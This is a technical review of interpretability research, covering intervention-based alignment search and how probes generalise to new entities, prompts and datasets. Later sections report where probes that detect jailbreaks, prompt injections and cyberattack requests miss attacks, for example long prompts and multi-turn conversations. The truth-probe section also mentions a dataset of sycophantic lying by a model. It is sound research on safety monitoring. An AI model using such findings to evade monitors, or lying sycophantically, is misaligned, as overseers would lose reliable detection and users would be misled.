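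Pythia-410M starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even when the model was randomly initialised. A linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely and approached 100 per cent only at the end. It still sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the linear map may also do part of the task itself.

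A low score can also mean that the search failed. For the untrained Pythia-31M, the map's training loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then fell suddenly. At 256 interventions per step, one pass through a million interventions takes about 3,900 steps, so a researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that there was no alignment. For one of five versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting points, even complex maps found no good alignment, although the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to poor training of the map.

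### Separate names for training and testing

In all these experiments on the indirect object task, the names in the test sentences also appeared in training. An appendix to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* repeats the experiment on layer 12 of Pythia-410M with no names shared between training and testing.

| Pythia-410M and type of map | IIA with shared names | IIA with separate names |
|---|---|---|
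| Untrained, non-linear | Nearly perfect | No alignment found |
| Fully trained, non-linear | Perfect | Perfect |
| Fully trained, linear | Close to perfect | Reasonably high |

The paper's main text says that with disjoint names the learned map fails to generalise and gets a low IIA, without limiting this result to the untrained network. But the appendix shows that maps on the trained network passed. The test can therefore separate a network that can do the task from one that can't, which makes it more useful than the main text suggests.

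The untrained network's high score with shared names can't come from memorised pairs of sentences. In the invented example, a million interventions would cover about 0.26 per cent of the 392 million combinations of base and source. A map that works on new combinations has to reuse something from the old ones, probably the names.

There are two likely reasons why such a map fails on new names. In an untrained network, each name is an unrelated random vector, so the map has to detect that two occurrences of a new name match without having been fitted on that name's vector. It also has to produce an activation that makes the random upper layers score one new name above another, and nothing it learned about the old names helps with that. A trained network already compares names and carries one of them to the output, so the map can use those computations for both old and new names. The experiment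 doesn't test the two difficulties separately.

The result covers one model size, one layer and one dataset. The search was erratic, so poor optimisation could also explain some of the failure. The score on the training pairs would help to settle this. If it is close to 100 per cent while the test score is low, the map has memorised the training names, but if both scores are low, it never fitted. Memorisation is more likely, since the same kind of map did fit an untrained Pythia-410M when names recurred.

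### When no entity recurs

Hierarchical equality is a harder test of the idea that new entities expose a false alignment. Sutter and colleagues drew every number in the inputs from a continuous range between −0.5 and 0.5. They made x₁ equal x₂ in half of the inputs, and x₃ equal x₄ in half, but two separately drawn inputs will practically never share a vector. They trained the map on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The test vectors were therefore as new to the map as the names in an entity-disjoint split, but the map on the untrained network still scored over 80 per cent.

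A table of familiar vectors could not produce that score, so the map must have learned something that carries over to new vectors, presumably an approximate check of whether two vectors are equal. A random network passes on enough of its input for such a check to work, and the map can then write the result in a form that the remaining layers turn into the right answer. Writing the result is easier here than in the indirect object task because there are only two possible answers. The map needs to find just one region of activations that yields "true" and one that yields "false", and it can use them for every input. In the indirect object task the answers are names, so each new name adds another possible answer.

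Holding out entities therefore catches a map that has memorised entities, but not a map that computes the variable itself. A second artificial task shows this for networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. It has six vectors, and there are two ways to get the answer:

- **And-or-and:** compute P = (x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) and Q = (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆), then answer "P or Q".
- **And-or:** compute R = (x₃ = x₄) and S = (x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆), then answer "R and S".

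And-or and and-or-and always agree on ordinary inputs but can differ after a swap. Suppose only x₁ = x₂ holds in the base input and only x₃ = x₄ holds in the source input, so the answer to both is "false". Under and-or, taking R from the source makes both R and S true, which changes the answer to "true". Under and-or-and, P and Q are false in both inputs, so no swap between the inputs can change the answer.

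Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to hold different intermediate values in their second layer, one following the and-or-and algorithm and the other and-or. They then froze the networks and searched for both algorithms in each. Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases. In the and-or-and network, they scored about 100 per cent for and-or-and and 75 per cent for and-or. In the and-or network, they scored about 100 per cent for and-or and 65 per cent for and-or-and. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished in the and-or-and network, and both algorithms scored 100 per cent in the and-or network. The inputs were again vectors from a continuous range, so the networks were tested on new entities, but this did not reveal which algorithm was wrong.

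A network trained to hold P and Q might also hold R and S in some non-linear form, in which case the high score for and-or would partly reflect what the network represents. IIA can't show whether this is so, because the score would be the same whether the map extracted R and S from the network or computed them from the inputs.

Comparing the trained network with a random one doesn't rule out memorisation either. On untrained networks, non-linear maps often scored above 80 per cent for these two algorithms. On trained networks, the wrong algorithm scored close to 100 per cent, so it would pass a check that only requires a trained network to score higher than an untrained one.

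### How much a map can memorise

Non-linear maps failed on one algorithm, the one that copies x₁ into a variable. Their IIA stayed around 50 per cent even on the trained network, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues scored the map on its own training data. It scored over 99 per cent when trained on 1,000 interventions, but never above 55 per cent when trained on the full 1.28 million. The map was large enough to memorise a thousand cases but not a million, and it did not learn a general rule instead.

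They also checked whether the network had lost information about its inputs. In ten separate repetitions, no two of 1.28 million random inputs gave the same activation, so the information was still there, but it was hard to use because training had pushed many activations very close together. In the first layer, the closest pair with the same truth values for both equalities was about 0.0006 apart, while the closest pair with different values was 0.011 apart. In the third layer, the distances were 0.0003 and 0.015. The network kept activations well apart when the truth values differed, and pushed them together when the inputs differed only in other ways, such as the exact value of x₁.

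More data helped the invented lookup table for names, which had only 19,800 rows to fill. But with continuous vectors, more data always brings new cases, so a map that relies on memorising fits a smaller share of them as the sample grows. A simple check is to fit the same map to larger and larger samples and track its training score. A fall from 99 per cent to 55 per cent shows that the first score came from memorising.

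This check has the same limit as testing on new entities. It would not have flagged the untrained network that scored over 80 per cent, because the map for that network had learned from the full 1.28 million interventions and scored well on fresh ones. The theorem covers any algorithm, but in these experiments gradient descent found false alignments only for variables that are simple functions of the input, such as whether two vectors are equal, and failed to find one when the variable was the exact value of a vector.

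### Restricting the map

If new data can't expose a map that computes the variable itself, the remaining option is to make the map too simple to do so. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to think the network stores the relevant variable linearly. Everyone else has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, as in the unresolved debate about powerful probes. Their results give linear maps some support, since these maps identified the right algorithm in networks where it was known and followed Pythia's accuracy during training, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Allowing only linear maps is also circular, because it assumes an answer to how the network stores its variables.

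Assuming linearity may exclude few variables in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although some had been found in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. This evidence is somewhat one-sided, since most searches have used linear maps, which would have missed a non-linear variable. Linear maps are also not a complete safeguard, because they can find features that pass held-out tests although the network doesn't use them, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* (2026).

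Random splits remain in use with this method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies distributed alignment search to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, in tasks about months, weekdays, hours and addition. For each task, the researchers sampled 4,096 random pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, trained on 3,584 and tested on the other 512. There are only seven weekdays, so the same days appear on both sides of the split. To choose their training settings, they searched for a block of eight directions. Each of the model's activations has 4,096 numbers, so specifying that block takes 32,768 numbers, or about nine per training pair.

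The results on Pythia-410M suggest that a linear map on a competent model has a good chance of working under a stricter split. Testing this on weekdays would mean fitting the map without any prompts that involve, say, Thursday, and then swapping Thursday in. This is more demanding than using new names in the indirect object task, where the variable was the order of the names and both orders occurred in training. Thursday is itself a value of the variable, so the map would have to work for a value missing from its training data.

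## How do intervention benchmarks hold out entities and prompts?

Random splits like the one for weekdays are common, but several studies have tested alignments on inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a specific way. An early example used Alpaca, a 2023 instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters.

### New prices, contexts and answer words

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca to say "yes" if an amount of money fell inside a price bracket, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and "no" otherwise. Alpaca got 85 per cent right. They compared four algorithms it might be using. Of the two that fitted best, one checks the amount against the lower bound and the other checks it against both bounds, and each result is stored as a yes-or-no variable. They searched for these variables with Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment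 search (DAS) that also learns how many coordinates to swap. Its orthogonal matrix has 16.8 million parameters, which gives it ample capacity to memorise. The best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.90 for the algorithm with one bound and 0.86 for the one with two, against 0.70 and 0.72 for the other algorithms.

They then changed the inputs without refitting the map. A map trained only on the bracket from $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 there and 0.95 on the bracket from $2.51 to $5.51. A map that only detected amounts above $5.49 would have been wrong about amounts between $2.51 and $5.49, so this one probably represents the result of the comparison. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction lowered IIA from 0.86 to 0.83, and so did asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

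These small drops slightly understate how much the alignment worsened, because each figure is the highest over all the layers and token positions tried. With the new answer words, alignment got worse in the last few layers at the final token, where Alpaca is already computing the word it will output, but the maximum doesn't show this. Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, a kind of input most later benchmarks leave out. IIA was 0.71 on these, so the same variables seem to be involved in many of Alpaca's mistakes.

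The changed inputs had a much larger effect on an untrained network. On a LLaMA-7B (the architecture behind Alpaca) with random weights, the search reached an IIA of up to 69 per cent, where always giving the more common answer scores 66. The IIA fell to zero on all the changed inputs and on a second random network. The map merely made the network output "yes" or "no", and Wu and colleagues could make it output "dog" and "give" just as well.

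A method that can produce any chosen pair of words needs a control, so *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks, adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks from probes to interventions. DAS performed very well on the real tasks, and the control makes it fairer to compare DAS with less flexible methods.

### Changing one fact and leaving the others

The price task has one or two variables, and a good swap only has to change the answer. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether the swap leaves everything else unchanged. It covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations) and 23 attributes, such as a city's continent or a laureate's birth year.

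Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". If a block of coordinates holds the continent, swapping it should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should still give "French". For an attribute A, the benchmark computes three scores:

Cause(A) = share of swaps, on prompts about A, that give the source entity's value

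Iso(A) = share of swaps, on prompts about other attributes, that keep the base entity's value, averaged over those attributes

Disentangle(A) = ½ [ Cause(A) + Iso(A) ]

The Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. An intervention that does nothing scores near 0 on Cause and near 100 on Iso, so its Disentangle score is about 50. It can be somewhat higher when the two entities share a value, as Paris and Rome share a continent. A Disentangle score of 50 is therefore not evidence that a method has found anything.

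Huang and colleagues provide two splits. The entity split puts half of the entities in the training set, a quarter in a development set for choosing settings, and a quarter in the test set, and uses the same templates in all three sets. The context split divides the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. They tested seven methods on Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023, using 2,800 entities and the templates on which the model was most accurate. Each method intervened on the activation at the entity's last token. The table gives average Disentangle scores.

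| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement (baseline) | The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | Directions in which activations vary most | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Selected latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Directions a linear probe relies on | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary mask | Selected single coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
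| DAS | A learned block of directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task binary mask | As above, also trained on Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | As above, also trained on Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The methods trained on the results of swaps did best, and multi-task DAS, which the same study introduced, came first on both splits. Several of the other methods were no better than doing nothing. The results are for a 2023 model, but the differences between the two splits are still informative.

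### Why new entities were usually harder

Multi-task DAS scored 5.5 points lower on new entities than on new prompts. The gap was far bigger for linear probes. Their accuracy was at least 0.99 on new prompts for all 23 attributes, but on new entities it ranged from 0.96 for a city's continent to 0.01 for a laureate's birth year and 0.00 for a verb's past tense.

Part of the reason is that the context split changes less than it seems to. Llama2-7B processes text from left to right, so the activation on an entity depends only on the text up to that point. Two of the verb templates begin with "present tense:" and the verb, then prompt for either the past tense or the third person, so the activation on the verb is identical in both. Even when the preceding text does change, the probe has already seen the entity and can use the answer stored for it.

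The entity split, by contrast, can also hold out values of the attribute. There are only six continents, so all are likely to occur in training. But every verb has its own past tense, so a probe cannot predict the past tense of new verbs. Swaps avoid this limit because the new value comes from the source activation and the network turns it into a word. Yet multi-task DAS changed the past tense correctly for only 1.2 per cent of swaps on new verbs, and for 17.3 per cent on new prompts.

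On new verbs, ordinary DAS changed the past tense in 92.0 per cent of swaps but preserved the other attributes in only 11.9 per cent, so it was swapping more or less the whole verb. The multi-task version preserved the other attributes in 88.4 per cent of swaps but changed almost nothing. Averaged over all the verb attributes, it scored 49.5, about the same as no intervention. Neither method found a part of the activation that held only the past tense of a new verb, and such a part may not exist at that layer.

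The results for Nobel laureates also depend on the attribute. With multi-task DAS, the Cause score for the year of the award was 4.0 on new people and 27.4 on new prompts. For country of birth, the scores were 28.0 and 72.8. For gender, which has very few values, the score was not lower on new people (78.0) than on new prompts (73.0).

Cities are the exception, because all seven methods did slightly worse on new prompts than on new cities. For physical objects, all seven did worse on new objects than on new prompts. Huang and colleagues intervened at layer 16 for cities and at layer 7 for the other types, and they also found that features from early layers fail on unseen cities. A plausible explanation is that at layer 7 the activation mostly identifies the entity, and the network has yet to retrieve many of its attributes. To change one attribute there, a map would have to pick out the parts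 of each entity's identity that lead to it, and what it learned from some entities wouldn't transfer to others. By layer 16, the network may represent the country and continent in a form that all cities share.

Most of the drop in score on new prompts for cities comes from the language attribute, where multi-task DAS had a Cause score of 51.7 on new cities but 20.0 on new prompts. There are 90 city templates for six attributes. If they are evenly spread, each attribute has 15, with about four in the test set. One or two awkward templates could therefore decide an attribute's score, even though the context test for cities has 33,000 pairs of prompts. The entity test uses about 200 cities, so no single city affects the score much.

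RAVEL's two splits test new entities and new prompts separately, but not together. The benchmark also has no random split as a baseline, so the results show which change was harder, but not how much either one lowered scores.

### More expressive methods

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed block of directions with a hypernetwork, a second network that constructs the intervention for each case. The hypernetwork takes as input a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's activations on both prompts, then selects which tokens to intervene on and which directions to swap. On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS had an average Disentangle score of 84.7, against 76.0 for multi-task DAS. The main results give one set of scores for each entity type, without separating new entities from new prompts.

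A hypernetwork can score well on both Cause and Iso without finding the attribute. If it can detect which attribute the base prompt asks about, it can make a crude swap when that attribute is the target and do nothing when it isn't. Testing on new cities wouldn't expose this shortcut, because it doesn't depend on the city. Sun and colleagues blocked it by hiding the part of the base prompt that names the attribute.

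Changing the intervention at test time exposed another shortcut. During training, the hypernetwork can blend activations from several tokens, but in testing each source token must be paired with a single base token. Three versions, trained with different penalties on blending, all scored about 94 when blending was allowed. Only the version with a moderate penalty also worked with single pairs. The other two had learned something closer to steering the model than to locating a concept.

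Another check is whether the network reads and writes an attribute in the same place. The best version of HyperDAS usually read from the last token of the source entity but wrote to the second-last token of the base entity. When Sun and colleagues made it treat both prompts alike, its score dropped from 84.7 to 76.9, barely above multi-task DAS. Most of the improvement therefore depended on letting the two positions differ, which is hard to justify if the aim is to find where the model stores an attribute. A single symmetric hypernetwork trained on all five entity types scored 54.8. Its Iso scores were high but its Cause scores were between 2.0 and 21.6, because it had mostly learned to leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

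### Unseen and shifted test data in MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for circuits and another for locating variables. Each of its main tasks has a training set, a validation set, a public test set and a private test set. Researchers submit their method's output to a server that scores it on the private set, so they can't tune the method to the final test. However, the private set comes from the same distribution as the other data, so it doesn't test generalisation under distribution shift.

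The indirect object task is the clearest case of a shift. *MIB* says in its main text that the private test set contains new names and objects, and in an appendix that all four sets use separate templates, names, objects and places. If so, even the public test holds out both entities and templates, which neither of RAVEL's splits does. Each set has 10,000 examples, drawn from a total of 43 templates and 166 names.

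Mueller and colleagues describe no such separation for the other tasks. For arithmetic, they list all pairs of one- and two-digit numbers and phrase each in six templates, so a test question may use numbers and a template that also appear in training. The multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects share one format, and each test set has only 50 questions. The school science questions are more varied, but the training and test questions come from the same collection.

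The benchmark controls the pairs of prompts for each swap more carefully, and includes pairs that change both the position of the right answer and the labels. In a multiple-choice example from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), the base question asks for the colour of coconuts and labels its options X, C, P and A, with the right answer second. The source question uses the labels K, B, Q and D, with the right answer fourth. The network should output "A", the fourth label in the base question, if a swap transfers the answer's position, and "D" if it transfers the answer's label. If both questions used the ordinary labels A to D, both swaps would give "D", and adding more questions labelled this way would not distinguish the two variables.

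For cities, half of the source prompts ask about an attribute and half are sentences from Wikipedia that mention the city. In tests on the country variable in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, the Wikipedia sentences generally gave lower IIA. They are a stricter test because a source prompt that doesn't ask for anything is less likely to produce the right answer by coincidence.

DAS had the best results overall. On the multiple-choice task, it located the position of the answer in Gemma-2 with an IIA of 96 per cent at the best layer and 79 per cent on average. Attributes of cities were harder, and DAS averaged between 54 and 75 per cent over layers on two models. Doing nothing would score about 50 per cent, since only half of the test swaps should change the answer.

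We can't tell from these scores how much a shift in the data lowers performance. The indirect object task has new names and templates, but its scores for locating variables are squared errors in predicting how strongly GPT-2 small prefers one name to the other, so they can't be compared with IIA on the other tasks. The benchmark also gives one set of scores for locating variables, whereas it reports public and private results separately for circuits.

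| Study | What is fitted | New at test time | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Alpaca | Orthogonal matrix and size of block | Price bracket | IIA 0.94 to 0.95 |
| | | Irrelevant context, or answer words | IIA 0.86 to 0.83 |
| Wu and colleagues, untrained LLaMA-7B | Same | Any of these changes | IIA up to 0.69, then 0 |
| Sutter and colleagues, Pythia-410M | Non-linear map | Names | No drop if trained; alignment lost if untrained |
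| Huang and colleagues, Llama2-7B | Block of directions for each attribute | Entities, or templates | 60.1 and 65.6, with no random split for comparison |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama3-8B | Hypernetwork | Single pairs of tokens in place of blends | Two of three versions fail |
| Mueller and colleagues, several models | Directions or masks for each variable | Names, objects, places and templates in one task; otherwise new examples | Not measured for variables |

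### Results from 2026

Muratore and Mathis report recent results on MIB with a method that learns a linear block of directions, as DAS does, but needs no complete algorithm or prepared list of prompt pairs. The researcher lists the possible answers and gives a rule for which answer a swap should produce. The training targets then come from the model's own answers to randomly paired prompts. With the same amount of data and training, the method performs about as well as supervised alignment. It also benefits from a larger pool of source prompts than a fixed list of pairs provides.

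Taking the targets from the model allows the test data to include inputs that the model gets wrong. RAVEL and MIB keep only inputs that the model gets right, or nearly always gets right, so their scores don't cover its mistakes. On science questions, Muratore and Mathis withheld the correct answers, and their method predicted the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a block of directions trained on the correct answers did. With a version also trained for control, they could request an answer directly, without a source prompt, and 94.8 per cent of held-out requests succeeded. Some requests were for answers that no prompt in the data produces, so this tests more of the variable's range. Parity on MIB is weaker evidence of generalisation, because most of the benchmark's tasks don't hold out entities or templates.

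RAVEL is still in use. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) runs it as part of SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, and again averages the scores for changing one attribute and preserving the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses multi-task DAS to try to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, choosing layer 14 after a search. Of the city attributes, language transferred worst to new prompts on Llama2-7B, so an alignment for it should be tested on new templates as well as new cities.

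## What happens to probes when the whole dataset is new?

New cities and new templates usually come from the same benchmark, whose makers chose the topics, wrote or filtered the texts in one style and decided what each label means. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise attempts to trick a language model, with role-play stories as the attacks and office emails as the harmless texts. Changing the names leaves every story an attack and every email harmless, so a probe that only distinguishes stories from emails passes an entity-disjoint split. It also passes a template-disjoint split if the attacks in the new templates are still stories and the harmless texts are still emails.

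Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out each dataset in turn. The probe can't benefit from formats, topics or labelling habits peculiar to the held-out dataset, because they were absent from its training data, but it can still use cues that all the datasets share.

### Sources that reveal the label

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used this method to test linear probes that detect malicious prompts. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or document that the model processes). The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, which Fomin merged into 17 for testing. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. For example, all the emails from the company Enron are benign, so a probe can label them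 correctly just by recognising that they are Enron emails.

The table gives the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. Chance is 0.5. Five-fold cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn, so every source appears in both the training and the test data.

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
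|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, but these didn't reveal the problem because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on them. On the jayavibhav dataset, accuracy was 94.5 per cent on the official test set but 69.1 per cent when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. On the safeguard dataset, it fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent. The results also vary between models. The Llama probe caught 98.9 per cent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections through software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

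A separate classifier could identify the source dataset of a prompt from the Llama activations 89.1 per cent of the time. A probe could therefore use the source as a shortcut, but it's harder to show that it does. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the source and retrained the probes. Accuracy on left-out datasets should have risen if those directions had carried only shortcuts, but it fell by 1.75 points overall. It rose by 21.4 points on a dataset of email attacks and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

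*Latent Undertow* repeated the evaluation with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and five probe designs on Llama-3.1-8B. The best design had a mean AUC of 0.918 on the seven left-out datasets that contained both classes, compared with 0.998 in distribution. Across all 29 left-out datasets, accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points, so it depended far more on which dataset was left out than on the probe design. All five designs flagged at least 97 per cent of the harmless conversations in one tool-use dataset as malicious. On InjecAgent, a linear probe on a single token caught every attack, while a design that takes the highest score over all tokens caught 6.6 per cent. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on a new dataset.

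Some of these failures may come from the threshold. A probe can rank malicious prompts above benign ones within a new dataset but score them all above a fixed threshold, so it flags every prompt. One design in *Latent Undertow* had a mean AUC of 0.844 within datasets but 0.747 when the researchers pooled the scores from all seven. Fomin's AUCs are also pooled, since most of the datasets have only one class. Differences in scale between separately trained probes may account for part of that gap too.

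### Essay topics and language skill

Source cues are unusually easy to exploit when each prompt dataset contains a single class, but probes can also exploit them when every source contains several labels. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' writing proficiency on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They used activations from seven models and 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages. Their score measures agreement with the official level and penalises large errors more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

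The probes scored 0.587 on average on a random split, but 0.379 when the researchers left out one corpus at a time. A baseline trained only on essay length, average sentence length and average word length scored 0.446 on the random split and 0.336 on new corpora, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the probes used topic and language as stand-ins for skill. Learners often write on set exam topics, which differ by level. Knowing the corpus also narrows down the level, since only two of the 806 Italian essays are above B1 and only one of the 488 essays in an English corpus is below it.

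The experiment doesn't isolate topic, however. Five of the seven languages appear in only one corpus, so leaving out that corpus also removes the language. The corpora also differ in how levels were assigned. One uses the average of three raters and another uses the course the learner was attending, so even a probe that measured skill perfectly might disagree with some labels. The baseline, which used only lengths, lost 0.110, about half of what the probes lost. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from differences in length and marking between the corpora.

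### Long prompts and conversations at Google

A company that monitors its models with probes also has to handle inputs that differ in form from the training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included short prompts and conversations of several turns but no long prompts, because training on those cost 22 times as much. To make long test prompts, they put a request before, after or among whole code repositories. The benign long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

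The table shows the percentage of attacks each probe missed and, in the last column, the percentage of long benign prompts it wrongly flagged.

| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, multi-turn | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
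| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |

The ordinary linear probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages a score over all tokens. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about a thousandth of that average. The probe in the second row is trained in the same way but uses the highest running average at test time, and it missed only 1.7 per cent. The linear weights could therefore still detect the attacks, and the first probe failed because of how it combined its scores. But the second probe also flagged 75.4 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A probe that takes the highest score within short windows avoided most of these false alarms.

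Multi-turn attacks remained difficult to detect even though the training data included some, because the test conversations differed from those in training. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, in the fourth row, missed 26.3 per cent of these attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the classifier, missed 13.5 per cent.

### Truth on new topics, negations and formats

True and false statements are easy to write on almost any subject, so truth is a convenient concept for testing probes on new data. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. But Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that a linear truth direction generalised across topics and sentence structures.

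The choice of layer explains part of this disagreement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probe was almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on negations such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. This means it ranked nearly every false negation above nearly every true one, whereas a probe with no information would have an AUC of about 0.5. These early probes may only detect whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the right answer for plain statements and the wrong one for negations.

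Probes from the middle layers worked on both plain and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much lay along one that doesn't. The shares were about 38 and 10 per cent at layer 7 and equal at layer 12, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse had by far the larger share. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) had examined only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies both directions, but that pattern now looks like a stage in the network's processing. Accuracy on plain statements gives no reason to prefer the middle layers, so a researcher would need negations in the validation data to choose the right layer.

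Even at a good layer, probes did worse on statements that required more steps than those they were trained on. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82 on them, so the activations contained the information in a linear form. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", transferred well to facts about cities, with an average AUC of 0.96 at layer 25, but did much worse on equations with two operations. The harder statements are also longer, and the experiment doesn't separate length from difficulty.

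The format of the statements also mattered. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the truth directions for simple facts nearly orthogonal to those for the plain statements. Probes trained on plain city facts lost much of their accuracy on the new format at some layers. But arithmetic probes transferred better to city facts when both the training and test statements used the new format than when neither did.

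Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth. Their statements were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these types worked on the others. They had an AUC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

- **Sycophantic lying:** the model answers a science question, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
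- **Expectation-inverted lying:** the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the dataset counts a true statement as the lie because it defies the user's expectation.

A probe that detected factual truth would get the labels in the expectation-inverted dataset backwards. Probes fail there partly because the dataset defines a lie differently, and changing names or topics would not reveal that difference. Sycophantic lying doesn't have this problem, so the failure on it is better evidence about the network.

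### Why the score drops

A probe's performance may drop on a new dataset because the probe learned a surface cue, such as a word or phrase, that doesn't predict the label there. The network might still have a general representation of the concept that a better-trained probe could find. Or the network may have no single representation of the concept, so a direction found in one domain doesn't exist, or represents something else, in another.

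A text-only baseline helps to test the first explanation. The researcher trains a classifier on the words or characters alone, using the same training and test sets as the probe. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) did this for the truth probes published by Marks and Tegmark. The table gives the accuracies. The probes were trained on activations from Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

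| Training statements | Test statements | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City facts and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City facts | Negated city facts | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The text-only classifier did no better than guessing on translations, so wording can't explain the probes' success there. On "smaller than", it got every statement wrong. If statements that begin with a large number tend to be true in the "larger than" data, they will tend to be false in the "smaller than" data. The 13B probe was wrong almost as often, which suggests it had learned a similar cue. Within the two number datasets, the text-only classifier scored 0.99 and 0.97, so a probe's high score on a random split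 of those data would be almost no evidence that the network represents truth.

Garg expresses a probe's result as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the text-only score, and the ceiling is the best score the full input allows. For the 13B probe on translations, U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. The floor depends on which text features the researcher includes, and adding more could raise it.

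When a text-only baseline matches a probe, the network may still represent the attribute, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that it does. Garg found that text-only classifiers predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from a conversation with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy, about the same as published probes on Llama-2-Chat. The conversations came from language models playing users with those attributes, so the wording was full of clues.

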